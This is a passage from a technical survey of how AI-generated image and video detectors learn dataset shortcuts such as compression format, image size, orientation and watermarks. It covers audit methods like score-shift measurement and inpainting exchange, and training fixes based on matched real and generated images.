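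The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend with image size. The synthetic images in its training data measured 512 by 512 pixels, close to the size of most of the photographs, so size did little to distinguish them from those photographs. The detector may still have used size to recognise photographs that were much larger or smaller.

### Retraining on matched data

If the detectors had learned shortcuts, removing the differences in format and size between real and generated images from the training data should change what they learn. Grommelt and colleagues first built training sets from photographs of JPEG quality 96 and an equal number of generated images compressed at the same quality. Detectors trained on these sets handled compressed test images better. The table gives accuracy averaged over all pairs of training and test generators.

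| JPEG quality of test images | Trained on original GenImage | Trained on images of quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

Average accuracy was still low at quality 60, so compression still affected the detectors after matched training. The results also varied widely between detectors. Before matched training, the BigGAN detector had labelled every generated image a photograph at quality 95, but afterwards it kept nearly all its accuracy down to quality 60.

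Matching the compression also slightly improved accuracy on generators not used in training. Grommelt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because all eight subsets shared the compression difference, so a detector that relied on it should have worked well on the other generators. They suggest that, without the shortcut, the networks had to learn more robust traces of the generation process. Another possible explanation is that diffusion models reproduce JPEG-like marks from their training photographs, and the original detectors may have learned to tell real JPEG marks from one generator's imitations, which would not help much with another generator's.

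They then also matched image size. This was practical only for the three generators with 512-pixel output, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong, because most ImageNet photographs are close to that size. They kept photographs with both sides between 450 and 550 pixels, cropped everything to 450 before resizing, and used equal numbers of real and generated images for each ImageNet category. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

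Average accuracy across the eight test generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 percent for ResNet50, and from 74.1 to 85.8 percent for Swin-T, a network of a different design. For one pair of training and test generators, accuracy rose by 41 points. But detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, whose images are the same size as Stable Diffusion's. This suggests that they had earlier done well on Wukong partly by recognising the image size.

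The second round of retraining changed the compression, the range of sizes, the cropping and the balance of subjects together, so the gain of more than 11 points shows how much the training data mattered but not how much each difference contributed. Later training sets go further, with each generated image made from a photograph, so *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) can treat matched content, size and format as an established starting point.

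### Repairs that move the cue

Many developers, including CNNSpot's, compress a random share of their training images. Grommelt and colleagues argue that this weakens the compression cue without removing it. The photographs are already JPEGs, so the selected ones are compressed twice, while the selected generated images are compressed only once. Double compression leaves different marks from single compression, so the two classes still differ.

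Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, ran into a similar problem with product-review photographs from an online marketplace. The hosting service had converted the photographs to WebP, while the generated images were JPEGs. Their best detector had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.09. After they saved the generated test images as WebP, this area fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 on the same files. This suggests that the conversion had not simply destroyed the evidence of generation, although those detectors were already weak on this data.

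The researchers first tried to fix this by converting the generated training images to WebP and retraining the detector. The retrained detector scored 0.9976 on converted test images but detected only 24.7 percent of generated images in their original format. The photographs had gone through the marketplace's encoder and the generated images through the researchers' own, so the detector could still separate the classes by their processing. Putting both classes through the same final resizing and WebP compression worked much better, raising the score on original files by about 0.18 in a comparison with three training runs per setting.

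Mismatched files can also distort the evaluation of a detector that was not trained on them. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested a method that runs an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and measures how closely the copy matches the original. On 1,500 GenImage pictures, one version seemed to improve under heavy JPEG compression, with AUC rising from 0.740 to 0.762. The photographs were already JPEGs, so further compression initially changed them less than it changed the PNG images. When Zhou and Wang first saved all the images as JPEGs at quality 95, the rise halved, and most of what remained came from BigGAN.

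### Image orientation

A detector can also learn a real generation trace too narrowly. In *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?*, Lorch and Böhme (2024) rotated photographs by random multiples of 90 degrees, then passed them through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL to make copies with the same content and size. A network trained to separate the photographs from the copies reached 100 percent accuracy.

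When Lorch and Böhme rotated the test images by 90 degrees, accuracy fell to 67 percent. The network still recognised the photographs but caught only 34.9 percent of the copies. Rotation by 90 degrees moves pixels without changing their values, so, unlike JPEG compression, it cannot have destroyed the evidence. Averaged noise residuals showed that the autoencoder leaves a high-frequency mark along the vertical axis of the spectrum but not the horizontal axis, and the network had apparently learned to recognise the mark only in that direction. The effect depends on the generator, since the same test with DALL·E Mini's autoencoder reduced the share of copies caught only from 99.9 to 97.9 percent.

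This shortcut arose because every copy in the training data happened to keep the orientation it had when it left the decoder, and file handling played no part. Someone could exploit it by generating a picture of a sideways scene and turning it upright. Training on rotated images is a likely remedy. In the related task of finding messages hidden in images, Lorch and Böhme found that this training removed almost all of the sensitivity to rotation.

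### Visible watermarks in AI video

Some companies put a visible watermark on the videos their generators produce. Anyone can remove the mark or copy it onto real footage. In *RobustSora*, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested whether video detectors depend on such watermarks. They evaluated ten models on 3,000 real videos and 3,500 videos from five generators. They then used an inpainting tool, which fills a region with plausible new content, to erase the watermarks from generated test videos, and added a Sora 2 watermark to real ones.

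Erasing the watermark from generated videos reduced the share the models caught by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Adding one to real videos made nine of the ten models flag more of them as generated, which lowered accuracy on those videos by 2.6 to 9.0 points. The smallest of these drops could be due to chance, as could the tenth model's slight improvement.

Inpainting over a watermark may damage other evidence, just as compressing a generated image may. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a placebo test on six models, inpainting a patch of equal area elsewhere in the frame and leaving the watermark alone. The models lost at most 2 points in this test, compared with 5.5 to 9.1 points when the watermark was erased. The largest effects were on videos from Sora 2, which has the most prominent watermark. Four models lost 11 to 14 points on these videos, but only 3 to 6 on those from Pika and Open-Sora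 2.

Retraining two of the models with some videos that had the watermark erased and some that had a false one added recovered 3 to 4 points on each test, which suggests that the models had learned the association from their data. Learning may not explain the whole effect, because D3, which Wang and colleagues describe as training-free, lost 6.6 points when the watermark was removed. D3 measures how frames change over time, and a fixed overlay could affect that measurement directly.

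### Properties that nobody tabulated

A data audit can find differences only in the properties it checks. *Fusion Under Component Failure* used a collection of 2,000 faces, all JPEGs of 1024 by 1024 pixels, so a table of formats and sizes would have shown no difference between the real and synthetic images. Their JPEG step sizes did differ, but the researchers measured these only after a reviewer asked about compression. By then they had reported an AUC of 0.996 for the best detector. Its AUC was 0.456 on a second collection of 80 screenshots, and they could not tell whether it failed because a compression cue was missing or because the images were unfamiliar.

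Grommelt and colleagues list differences that remained in their matched data. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of web images, while GenImage's photographs come from ImageNet, so a detector might learn to separate the styles of the two collections. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* notes more generally that detectors can still overfit to unknown shortcuts after researchers have suppressed the known ones.

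Video files have more properties to check. A video format stores some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames, and a header gives the type of each frame. In *Where the Real Clips Came From*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier only on the number of frames of each type. It separated real from generated clips on four benchmarks, with AUCs between 0.84 and 1.00. The AUC was 0.997 on one of them, AIGVDBench, even though its developers had put every video in the same format.

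Detectors that work on pixels do not read those headers, but other file properties can affect them indirectly. ReStraV, which tracks how a video's content changes between frames, repeats frames when a clip has fewer than 12 per second. In the benchmark GenVidBench, real clips had 30 frames per second and most of the generators produced 8, so repeated frames could reveal which clips were generated. When Cakiroglu and colleagues converted every clip to 8 frames per second, ReStraV's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.60.

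They also used a test that does not require naming the suspect property in advance. They trained a classifier on a detector's features to separate two collections of real videos. Neither collection contains generated clips, so any success must come from differences between the collections. ReStraV's features reached an AUC of 0.59, almost the same as the detector's score after the conversion. This shows that the features contain information about a clip's source, but not that the detector relies on it. The test also needs real clips from at least two labelled sources, which only one of the four benchmarks provided.

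Differences between collections can cause detectors to flag real videos as generated. Cakiroglu and colleagues set detection thresholds to flag 5 percent of the real clips in the training benchmark. At those thresholds, classifiers built on the features of ReStraV and another detector, WaveRep, each flagged at least 15 percent of the real clips in at least one other collection. Resetting the thresholds with real videos from the new collection brought the rate back to about 5 percent, but the classifiers then caught fewer generated clips.

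## Measuring bias by editing an image and comparing scores

Grommelt and colleagues exposed the compression shortcut in GenImage by compressing files and counting how many verdicts changed. A verdict changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so a photograph whose score rises from 0.05 to 0.45 is not counted. In *BIAS-ID*, published in May 2026, Ricker and colleagues instead run a detector on an image before and after transforming it, then subtract the first score from the second. An auditor can do this without access to the detector's weights or training data.

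### The score shift

Let C(x) be the score, between 0 and 1, that a detector gives image x. Let T be a transformation and l its level, for example JPEG compression at quality 80. The score shift is

Δ_l(x) = C(T_l(x)) − C(x)

A positive shift means the transformation moved the score towards "generated", and a negative shift means it moved the score towards "photograph". Subtracting the original score removes effects that both versions of the image share, such as a detector's tendency to give high scores to images from an unfamiliar collection.

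The mean score shift averages this over a set of images X:

M_l(X) = (1/|X|) Σ Δ_l(x), summed over the images x in X

Ricker and colleagues compute the mean shift separately for photographs (R) and generated images (F), because comparing the two distinguishes bias from a lack of robustness. Suppose a detector's mean score is 0.1 on photographs and 0.9 on generated images. If heavy compression destroys the evidence, the detector should become unsure, and both means should move to about 0.5. The mean shifts are then +0.4 and −0.4, which sum to zero. The detector has become less accurate but favours neither class, so it lacks robustness.

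Now suppose the detector has learned that compression marks indicate a photograph. Compression might then lower the mean score from 0.1 to 0.05 for photographs and from 0.9 to 0.2 for synthetic images. The shifts, −0.05 and −0.7, sum to −0.75. Ricker and colleagues treat a sum clearly different from zero as a sign of bias. Bias and poor robustness need different repairs. Training on compressed images can make a detector more robust, as long as compression leaves some evidence to find. To prevent a bias, developers need to remove the difference in compression between the classes from the training data.

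The aggregated transformation sensitivity (ATS) summarises the shifts over a set of levels L, such as ten JPEG qualities. For one class it is the plain average:

ATS(X) = (1/|L|) Σ M_l(X), summed over the levels l in L

For the detector as a whole it is

ATS(R, F) = (1/|L|) Σ |M_l(R) + M_l(F)|

The overall figure ranges from 0 to 2. Taking the absolute value at each level prevents a shift towards "photograph" at one quality from cancelling a shift towards "generated" at another.

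The test for bias assumes that a detector with no evidence gives a score near 0.5, but some detectors don't. A detector might look for a generation trace and classify an image as a photograph whenever it finds none. If compression erases the trace, photographs still score 0.1, while the score for generated images falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The two shifts sum to −0.8, so the detector counts as biased even though it has only lost evidence. The shift on photographs helps to distinguish bias from lost evidence, as in Grommelt and colleagues' control.

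### Three detectors with known training data

To check that the measure finds a known bias, Ricker and colleagues built three small detectors, each with a single trained layer on top of CLIP. They used 800 photographs and 800 matching images from the generator FLUX, and kept 200 of each for testing. For detector A, they compressed both classes at random JPEG qualities. For detector B, they compressed only the photographs, at quality 80, which reproduces the imbalance in GenImage. For detector C, they compressed only the generated images.

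| Detector | Compressed in training | ATS, photographs | ATS, generated images | Overall ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both classes | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| B | Photographs only | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| C | Generated images only | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

Compression shifted detector B's scores for both classes towards "photograph" and detector C's towards "generated", as expected from their training data. Detector A's scores hardly moved until quality 10, where those for the two classes shifted in opposite directions.

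An ordinary robustness test, which compresses all the test images to the same quality and reports overall accuracy, would have shown that A was better than B and C but would not have separated B from C. Under strong compression, B tends to call everything a photograph, so it is right about the photographs and wrong about the generated images. C tends to call everything generated and makes the opposite errors, so both have an accuracy near 50 percent.

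Ricker and colleagues also measured accuracy for every combination of photograph quality and generated-image quality. The robustness test covers only the combinations where the two qualities are equal, and there B and C look much alike. The detectors differ most when the qualities are unequal. With uncompressed photographs and compressed generated images, the cue pushes B toward the wrong answer on both classes and C toward the right one. Someone who relied on the robustness test could therefore deploy either detector without knowing which kind of file it would misclassify. Reporting accuracy separately for each class would show the direction of the errors but would still miss score shifts that don't cross the threshold.

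### Six released detectors

Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors under six transformations: JPEG compression, WebP compression, enlarging, shrinking, rotation and conversion to grayscale. UnivFD and RINE use features from CLIP, while AIDE and SPAI use frequency information. DRCT and B-Free were trained on generated images made from photographs, a method meant to prevent shortcuts.

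The main test set paired 1,000 photographs from RAISE-1k, a collection of raw camera files, with images that 11 generators had made from descriptions of those photographs. A second set paired 2,163 photographs from the CLIC2020 collection with images from four generators. For JPEG compression, the results on the main set were:

| Detector | ATS, photographs | ATS, generated images | Overall ATS |
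|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 0.045 | −0.093 | 0.075 |
| RINE | 0.149 | −0.148 | 0.150 |
| UnivFD | 0.063 | −0.073 | 0.151 |
| DRCT | 0.218 | −0.065 | 0.184 |
| SPAI | 0.099 | −0.222 | 0.275 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 | 1.074 |

The formula takes absolute values because score changes in opposite directions can cancel. RINE's two class averages cancel almost exactly, yet its overall sensitivity is 0.150. Mild compression, at quality 90, lowered its mean score by 0.25 on generated images and did not change it on photographs, which favoured "photograph". Severe compression, at quality 10, raised the mean score by 0.31 on photographs and lowered it by 0.13 on generated images, a net shift towards "generated".

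AIDE's figures are close to those of detector B, which Ricker and colleagues deliberately trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed generated images. AIDE was trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, which have the same imbalance in GenImage, so it likely learned a compression shortcut. Ricker and colleagues suggest that AIDE's use of frequency information, which JPEG alters, may also contribute. Lost generation traces cannot explain the large fall on photographs, which have none.

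AIDE's accuracy and AUC rose under compression on the main set, even though its scores moved towards "photograph". Before compression, AIDE gave the RAISE-1k photographs a mean score of 0.64, so it wrongly flagged many of them. Saving the images as JPEG at quality 100, the mildest setting, lowered that mean to 0.14, while the mean for generated images fell from 0.80 to 0.50. Compression therefore corrected many false alarms and widened the gap between the classes. On the second set, the same setting also lowered both means, but AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.61. The score shifts show the same bias on both sets, but you can't tell this from AUC alone because it rose on one set and fell on the other.

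Every detector was biased under at least one of the six transformations, and rotation affected all of them. SPAI was the most sensitive to colour. Converting generated images to grayscale reduced its mean score from 0.87 to almost zero, perhaps because it had learned from grayscale photographs that missing colour indicates a real image. Grayscale also moved RINE's scores towards "photograph", though less.

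RINE and DRCT had both handled JPEG fairly well, but WebP moved RINE's scores towards "photograph" and DRCT's towards "generated". Ricker and colleagues suspect that a detector responds unpredictably to a format missing from its training data. If so, an unfamiliar format can also cause a net shift in scores, without any imbalance between the classes in training. The measure shows which way a transformation shifts the scores, but finding the cause requires further study of the training data.

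The estimates need fairly few images. For JPEG, 500 images per generator gave nearly the same results as 1,000, and even with 50, AIDE's estimated overall sensitivity was 1.128 instead of 1.074.

### Matching photographs and generated images

Developers can try to prevent these biases by making each generated training image from a photograph, so that both images have the same subject, size and, ideally, processing history. Four versions of this method differ mainly in how much of the generator they use and how closely the generated image matches the photograph.

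Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *DRCT*, encode each photograph with Stable Diffusion, add noise, remove it and decode the result. They label this reconstruction "generated", although it looks almost the same as the photograph. The training set also contains ordinary generated images and reconstructions of those.

The method adds a contrastive penalty to the usual penalty for wrong scores. For two images a distance D apart in the network's internal features, the contrastive penalty is D² if their labels match and max(0, 1 − D)² if their labels differ. Training therefore pulls images of the same class together and pushes photographs away from their near-copies.

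With this training, UnivFD's mean accuracy on GenImage rose from 67.7 to 88.0 percent. DRCT still averaged 84.7 percent in a later test that compressed GenImage's generated images like its photographs, so file format explains little of its final score. But the matching is incomplete, because the ordinary generated images in the training set were not made from its photographs.

In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) passed 179,257 photographs through Latent Diffusion's encoder and decoder, with no noise or denoising, and trained a ResNet-50 to separate the originals from the copies. A detector that learns the marks the decoder leaves should also recognise images generated from text, because they come out of the same decoder. In one variant, they put each photograph and its copy in the same training batch with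 the same crop.

The detector trained on matched pairs was compared with a 2022 detector by Corvi and colleagues, which had learned from generated images of 256 by 256 pixels and photographs that were often larger. The older detector's training program cropped every image and resized the crop to 256 pixels, so it only ever enlarged crops of generated images but shrank many crops of photographs. The detector learned this difference in resizing. Its scores for Stable Diffusion images dropped sharply after a little shrinking, and its scores for photographs rose when they were enlarged. The scores of the detector trained on matched pairs changed much less, although it still failed when images were shrunk to an extreme degree.

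Matching also improved accuracy on images after random compression, resizing, blurring and colour changes. Of the images from the generator Playground altered in this way, the older detector caught 24.3 percent, the matched detector 61.3 percent and the variant with paired batches 76.4 percent. Sundara Rajan and colleagues also trained a detector on abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs and on autoencoder copies of those patterns. They started with a ResNet-50 that had learned to recognise objects from ImageNet photographs, but used no photographs to train it as a detector. It caught at least 98 percent of unprocessed images from each of the six groups of generators tested, but correctly recognised only 85 percent of real images. The experiment is good evidence that a detector can learn the marks a decoder leaves without using an image's content.

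Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) made the generated images for B-Free, described in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, with Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting model. When no region is selected for repainting, the model regenerates the whole picture with the same content. The process includes the denoising steps, which leave marks at lower frequencies than the autoencoder alone does. They also used the model to replace objects in the photographs, and made versions in which only the object was generated and the background kept its original pixels. They produced 309,102 generated images from 51,517 photographs.

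They compared several ways of building the training set, testing each on ten sources of images:

| Generated training images | Mean AUC | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made from text descriptions of the photographs | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| Autoencoder copies | 94.6% | 80.7% |
| Regenerated with diffusion steps | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| Regenerated, plus replaced objects | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| The same, with more varied replacements and further edits such as scaling and noise | 99.3% | 96.4% |

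Training the detector on autoencoder copies instead of images generated from text descriptions raised balanced accuracy by almost 19 points but AUC by only about one. The detector trained on text-based images already ranked most images correctly, but too many of its scores fell on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold. This is consistent with a bias that shifts the scores of both classes in the same direction, which lowers accuracy but mostly preserves the ranking. Adding the diffusion steps alone helped little. The other large gain came from replacing objects and making further edits, which add variety to the generated images rather than matching them more closely to the photographs.

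### A difference that matching left behind

Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that even autoencoder copies differ systematically from their photographs. JPEG compression has usually removed fine detail from the photographs, and the decoder puts fine detail back, so the copies are stronger at high frequencies. The detector SAFE caught 93 percent of such copies, but far fewer once the researchers removed a small band of the highest frequencies.

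Their method has three steps. It makes an autoencoder copy, replaces the copy's high-frequency coefficients with those of the photograph, and blends the result with the photograph:

x_mix = r · x_real + (1 − r) · x_syn

Here x_syn is the copy after the frequency replacement, and r is a random number between zero and a chosen maximum. With r = 0.3, each pixel takes 30 percent of its value from the photograph. The blend still carries some of the decoder's marks, so it keeps the label "generated".

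The researchers trained the same network on plain copies and on copies treated this way. The treatment raised balanced accuracy from 86.2 to 95.5 percent on GenImage, with the generated images compressed to match the photographs, and from 85.2 to 94.6 percent on Synthbuster. On Chameleon, a collection of heavily processed web images, balanced accuracy rose from 62.8 to only 74.3 percent.

The extra high-frequency strength that Chen, Xi and colleagues call a bias is partly a generation trace, because the decoder produces it. The upturn in the spectrum of autoencoder copies, described earlier, is a trace of the same kind. An uncompressed photograph also has more fine detail than a JPEG, so this trace is easy to confuse with the effects of ordinary handling. Their improved results suggest that a detector can do better without the trace, at least when other marks of the decoder remain, but don't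 show that SAFE was wrong to treat it as evidence of generation.

### Biases that remained in DRCT and B-Free

BIAS-ID found less JPEG bias in DRCT and B-Free than in AIDE, but matching had not made either detector neutral. WebP compression at quality 80 raised DRCT's mean score for RAISE-1k photographs from 0.35 to 0.90. On the second set, DRCT barely separated the classes even without edits, with mean scores of 0.79 for photographs and 0.80 for generated images. WebP raised these scores by less than 0.2, but a score of 0.79 can rise by at most 0.21. Sensitivity figures are hard to compare when the starting scores differ this much.

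B-Free handled WebP compression well. At quality 10, its mean score rose by 0.16 for photographs and fell by 0.19 for generated images, close to the pattern expected from lost evidence. However, rotating the images by 90 degrees raised its mean score for RAISE-1k photographs from 0.02 to 0.34 and left the mean for generated images at 0.93. Lorch and Böhme had explained sensitivity to rotation by the direction of the autoencoder's marks, but photographs have no such marks.

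Shrinking the second set to half size lowered B-Free's mean score for generated images from 0.50 to 0.17, while the mean for photographs rose only from 0.04 to 0.07. By the formula, this is a bias towards "photograph". One would also expect this result if shrinking erased a generation trace and the detector classified images without one as photographs, so it is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the rotation result.

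### Unknown shortcuts

*How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* warns that unknown shortcuts may remain even in matched training data, including that of B-Free and Dual Data Alignment. As evidence, it reports that one detector's loss fell to about 0.2 within roughly 100 training steps, which it attributes to shortcuts that are easy to learn. Adding slight random noise to the network's internal features kept the loss nearer 0.3 and improved accuracy on unfamiliar generators. As a remedy, the paper proposes training a second network to produce more useful noise.

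If the loss falls quickly, the classes were easy to separate, but a genuine trace can also be easy to learn. The network that Lorch and Böhme trained on photographs and autoencoder copies reached perfect accuracy, even though the two sets had no known difference in content, size or format. The improvement from noise could also come from a general reduction in overfitting.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues found that some of their photographs had WebP compression marks, which the autoencoder did not fully reproduce in its copies. Their detector learned to associate those marks with photographs, and compressing Stable Diffusion images with WebP sharply lowered their scores. The detector trained on abstract patterns with no compression history was much less sensitive to this change. Here the matching process itself created the difference between the classes, because the decoder reproduced the visible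 picture better than the compression marks.

Close matching can also make a detector too narrow. FLUX.1-dev's autoencoder has a very different design, and Sundara Rajan and colleagues' detector caught only 9.6 percent of its images, or 25.9 percent when trained with paired batches. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* argues that copies from a single source cover only some of the marks that generators leave, and combines several sources. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail on future generators that work completely differently.

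*Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trains a detector to compare its responses to the two images in a matched pair. It points out that earlier methods also match the images, but then train on them as if they were unrelated, each with its own label.

Matching the content of real and generated images does little by itself to protect detectors against ordinary image processing. *REALIS* (2026) collects 1.43 million real and generated images, covers 42 generators, and matches content by taking the prompt for each generated image from a real one. Even mild processing greatly reduced detectors' performance on these images, largely because the detectors flagged more real images as generated. AIDE has the opposite bias, so an auditor cannot assume that processing always makes images look more real to a detector.

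### Edits the auditor has to choose

A score-shift test covers only the transformations the auditor tries. An auditor who tested B-Free with JPEG compression alone would have found almost no bias and missed its response to rotation. The test images can also have unknown biases. Ricker and colleagues repeated some tests with RAISE-1k photographs at their original size, and UnivFD, DRCT and RINE scored these higher than the resized versions, although most of the score shifts stayed similar.

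This method cannot isolate the effect of content cues, for a different reason. A program can compress a portrait without changing its subject, but it cannot turn the portrait into a landscape and keep everything else fixed. Inpainting a new object would add a generator's marks to a photograph, so a change in score could come from the marks or the object. Text is easier to edit in this respect because an auditor can replace a single word.

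The restriction matters because detectors' scores vary with the source of the pictures. Guillaro and colleagues compared two groups of DALL·E 3 images, one made to match photographs from RAISE and the other to match photographs from COCO. RINE's scores for the two groups fell largely on opposite sides of the threshold, although the same generator made both. The difference could come from the subject matter or from how each group was prepared, and the score shift alone is not enough to determine which.

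## Swapping pixels and frequency bands between real and generated images

An edit such as JPEG compression changes a whole image at once, so the resulting change in score does not show which regions or frequencies the detector relied on. Researchers can narrow this down by taking a photograph and a generated near-copy of it, swapping one region or frequency band between them, and scoring the mixed images. If a mixed image scores like the image that supplied the swapped part, the detector probably relies on that part.

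A swap replaces part of the picture with the matching part of its near-copy. Deleting the part would be simpler, but it would leave a picture with a grey hole or without its broad shapes. Such a picture is unlike anything in the training data, so the detector may respond to the damage.

### Restoring the pixels around an inpainted region

In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu swap regions of an inpainted photograph. To repaint one region, a latent diffusion model encodes the whole photograph, changes the encoding for that region and decodes the result. The rest of the picture looks the same, but the decoder has regenerated every pixel in it.

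Their test, Inpainting Exchange, puts the original pixels back outside the region. If x is the photograph, x_inp the inpainted version and M a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, the exchanged image is

x_ex = M · x_inp + (1 − M) · x

The exchange leaves the generated content unchanged. The researchers made 30,000 sets, each containing a photograph, its inpainted version and the exchanged version. The photographs show faces, streets, indoor scenes and general subjects, and the inpainting models were Kandinsky 2.2, OpenJourney and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The median inpainted region covered about 4 percent of the image. All three versions went through the same JPEG compression, so file format cannot explain differences between them.

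The researchers tested 14 released detectors on these images, and two commercial services, Hive and Sightengine, on 1,000 images each. The table gives results for seven of the 16 detectors. "Corvi" is the latent-diffusion detector by Corvi and colleagues, and DDA is the detector trained with Dual Data Alignment.

| Detector | Accuracy: inpainted | Accuracy: exchanged | Edited images caught: inpainted | Edited images caught: exchanged |
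|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 38.1% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| Hive | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |

UnivFD's results barely changed because it had already missed most of the edits. Across all 16 systems, those that did best on ordinary inpainting lost the most accuracy. Image damage is unlikely to explain these losses, since Hive's accuracy stayed at 88 percent or higher after blurring, JPEG compression or adding a bright spot. People also did worse on the exchanged images. In a study, 153 participants recognised 56.2 percent of them as edited, compared with 63.8 percent of the inpainted images.

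B-Free probably did best because its training data included some pictures with generated objects on original backgrounds. It did better than chance on small regions, although Nebioglu and colleagues describe its performance there as chance level. When the region covered less than 5 percent of the image, B-Free caught 95 percent of the inpainted images and 51 percent of the exchanged ones, while wrongly flagging only about 2 percent of photographs. When the region covered more than 40 percent, it caught 99 percent of the exchanged images.

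### Separating the region from its background

To check that the background was responsible, the researchers ran the Corvi detector on further mixtures. One reverses the exchange, putting the original pixels inside the region and the decoded background around it. Another comes from RePaint, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels and leaves the background unchanged.

| Image | Inside the region | Outside the region | Flagged as generated |
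|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Original | Original | 1% |
| Autoencoder copy | Decoded original | Decoded original | 91% |
| Standard inpainting | Generated | Decoded original | 89% |
| Reverse exchange | Original | Decoded original | 88% |
| Inpainting Exchange | Generated | Original | 11% |
| RePaint | Generated | Original | 10% |

The detector flagged 91 percent of autoencoder copies, which contain no new content. In inpainted pictures, removing the generated content made almost no difference, but removing the decoded background cut the share flagged from 89 to 11 percent. The detector therefore relied mainly on marks that the decoder left outside the edited region.

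The swaps involve very unequal areas, so this does not show that the detector ignores the region itself. When the region covers 4 percent of the picture, the reverse exchange leaves decoder marks on 96 percent of it, and Inpainting Exchange leaves them on 4 percent. A detector that responded equally to decoder marks anywhere in the frame would give much the same results. When the researchers showed the Corvi detector only the repainted regions of exchanged images, its accuracy was 75.3 percent, compared with 55.4 percent on the full images. For a CLIP-based detector, the figures were 87.4 and 56.3 percent. These detectors can recognise generated regions on their own but often miss them when unaltered pixels surround them. The commercial services were less accurate on the regions alone, at 60 and 65 percent.

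In an inpainted picture, the decoder leaves marks on the authentic parts as well as the generated ones, so the marks show that a model processed the image but not which parts it generated.

### How the autoencoder changes the spectrum

Nebioglu and colleagues attribute the background marks to the limited size of the autoencoder's compressed representation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, to a grid of 64 by 64 points with four values each, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The encoder can keep the broad shapes but not the random noise that a camera sensor adds to every pixel.

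If the decoder has learned to minimise squared error, its best output for a code z is the average of all the pictures x that could have produced it, written E[x|z]. The noise differs between those pictures and averages out. The variance of the original pictures splits into two parts:

Var(x) = Var(E[x|z]) + E[Var(x|z)]

The decoder reproduces the first part but loses the second, which contains the noise. Sensor noise is strongest relative to the scene at high frequencies, so the copies should be weaker there.

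The researchers also measured how far the background's spectrum had shifted after each stage. The shift was 17.9 after the autoencoder alone, 18.2 after adding diffusion steps that left the background's code unchanged, and 18.4 after full inpainting. The autoencoder therefore accounts for 97 percent of the total shift.

That measurement is good evidence for the source of the shift but not for its direction. Training for real autoencoders rewards sharp, realistic detail as well as low squared error, so a decoder may generate fine texture to replace what it lost. Chen, Xi and colleagues found autoencoder copies that were stronger at high frequencies than the JPEG photographs they were made from, the opposite of what the averaging argument predicts. Whether a copy gains or loses strength probably depends on the decoder, the frequency band and how much detail compression had already removed from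 the photograph.

The Corvi detector's dependence on the highest frequencies is also uncertain. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3, which removes most fine detail, lowered its AUC on inpainted images only from 0.989 to 0.944. Spectral peaks explain part of its response to autoencoder copies. When Mandelli and colleagues removed the peaks at multiples of 1/16 from copies made with three autoencoders, the latent-diffusion detector lost 41 percent of its detections on average.

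### Seams and other marks of the swap

Pasting pixels from one image into another can itself leave detectable traces. The two parts may meet at a visible edge, and they have different processing histories. Blending the edge may not help, because it leaves marks such as smoothing or resampling along the boundary, which *EDGER* (2026) uses to find edited regions.

The reverse exchange helps show whether detectors are reacting to the boundary between the two parts, because it has the same boundary as Inpainting Exchange. The Corvi detector flagged 88 percent of one set and 11 percent of the other, so the boundary did not determine its verdict. Nebioglu and colleagues also tried seven ways of joining the two parts, and accuracy stayed between 53 and 62 percent. Softening the boundary increased the share of edited images caught from 11.4 to 19.0 percent for the Corvi detector and from 10.2 to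 22.0 percent for Hive, perhaps because blending added its own marks.

The researchers also tried denoising the inpainted images and adding artificial sensor noise with a matching spectrum, instead of pasting in the original pixels. This lowered the Corvi detector's accuracy only to 83.3 percent, whereas pasting lowered it to 55.4 percent. They conclude that detectors use exact camera noise and JPEG block patterns, which only the original pixels can restore. Alternatively, the denoiser may have left some of the decoder's marks in place.

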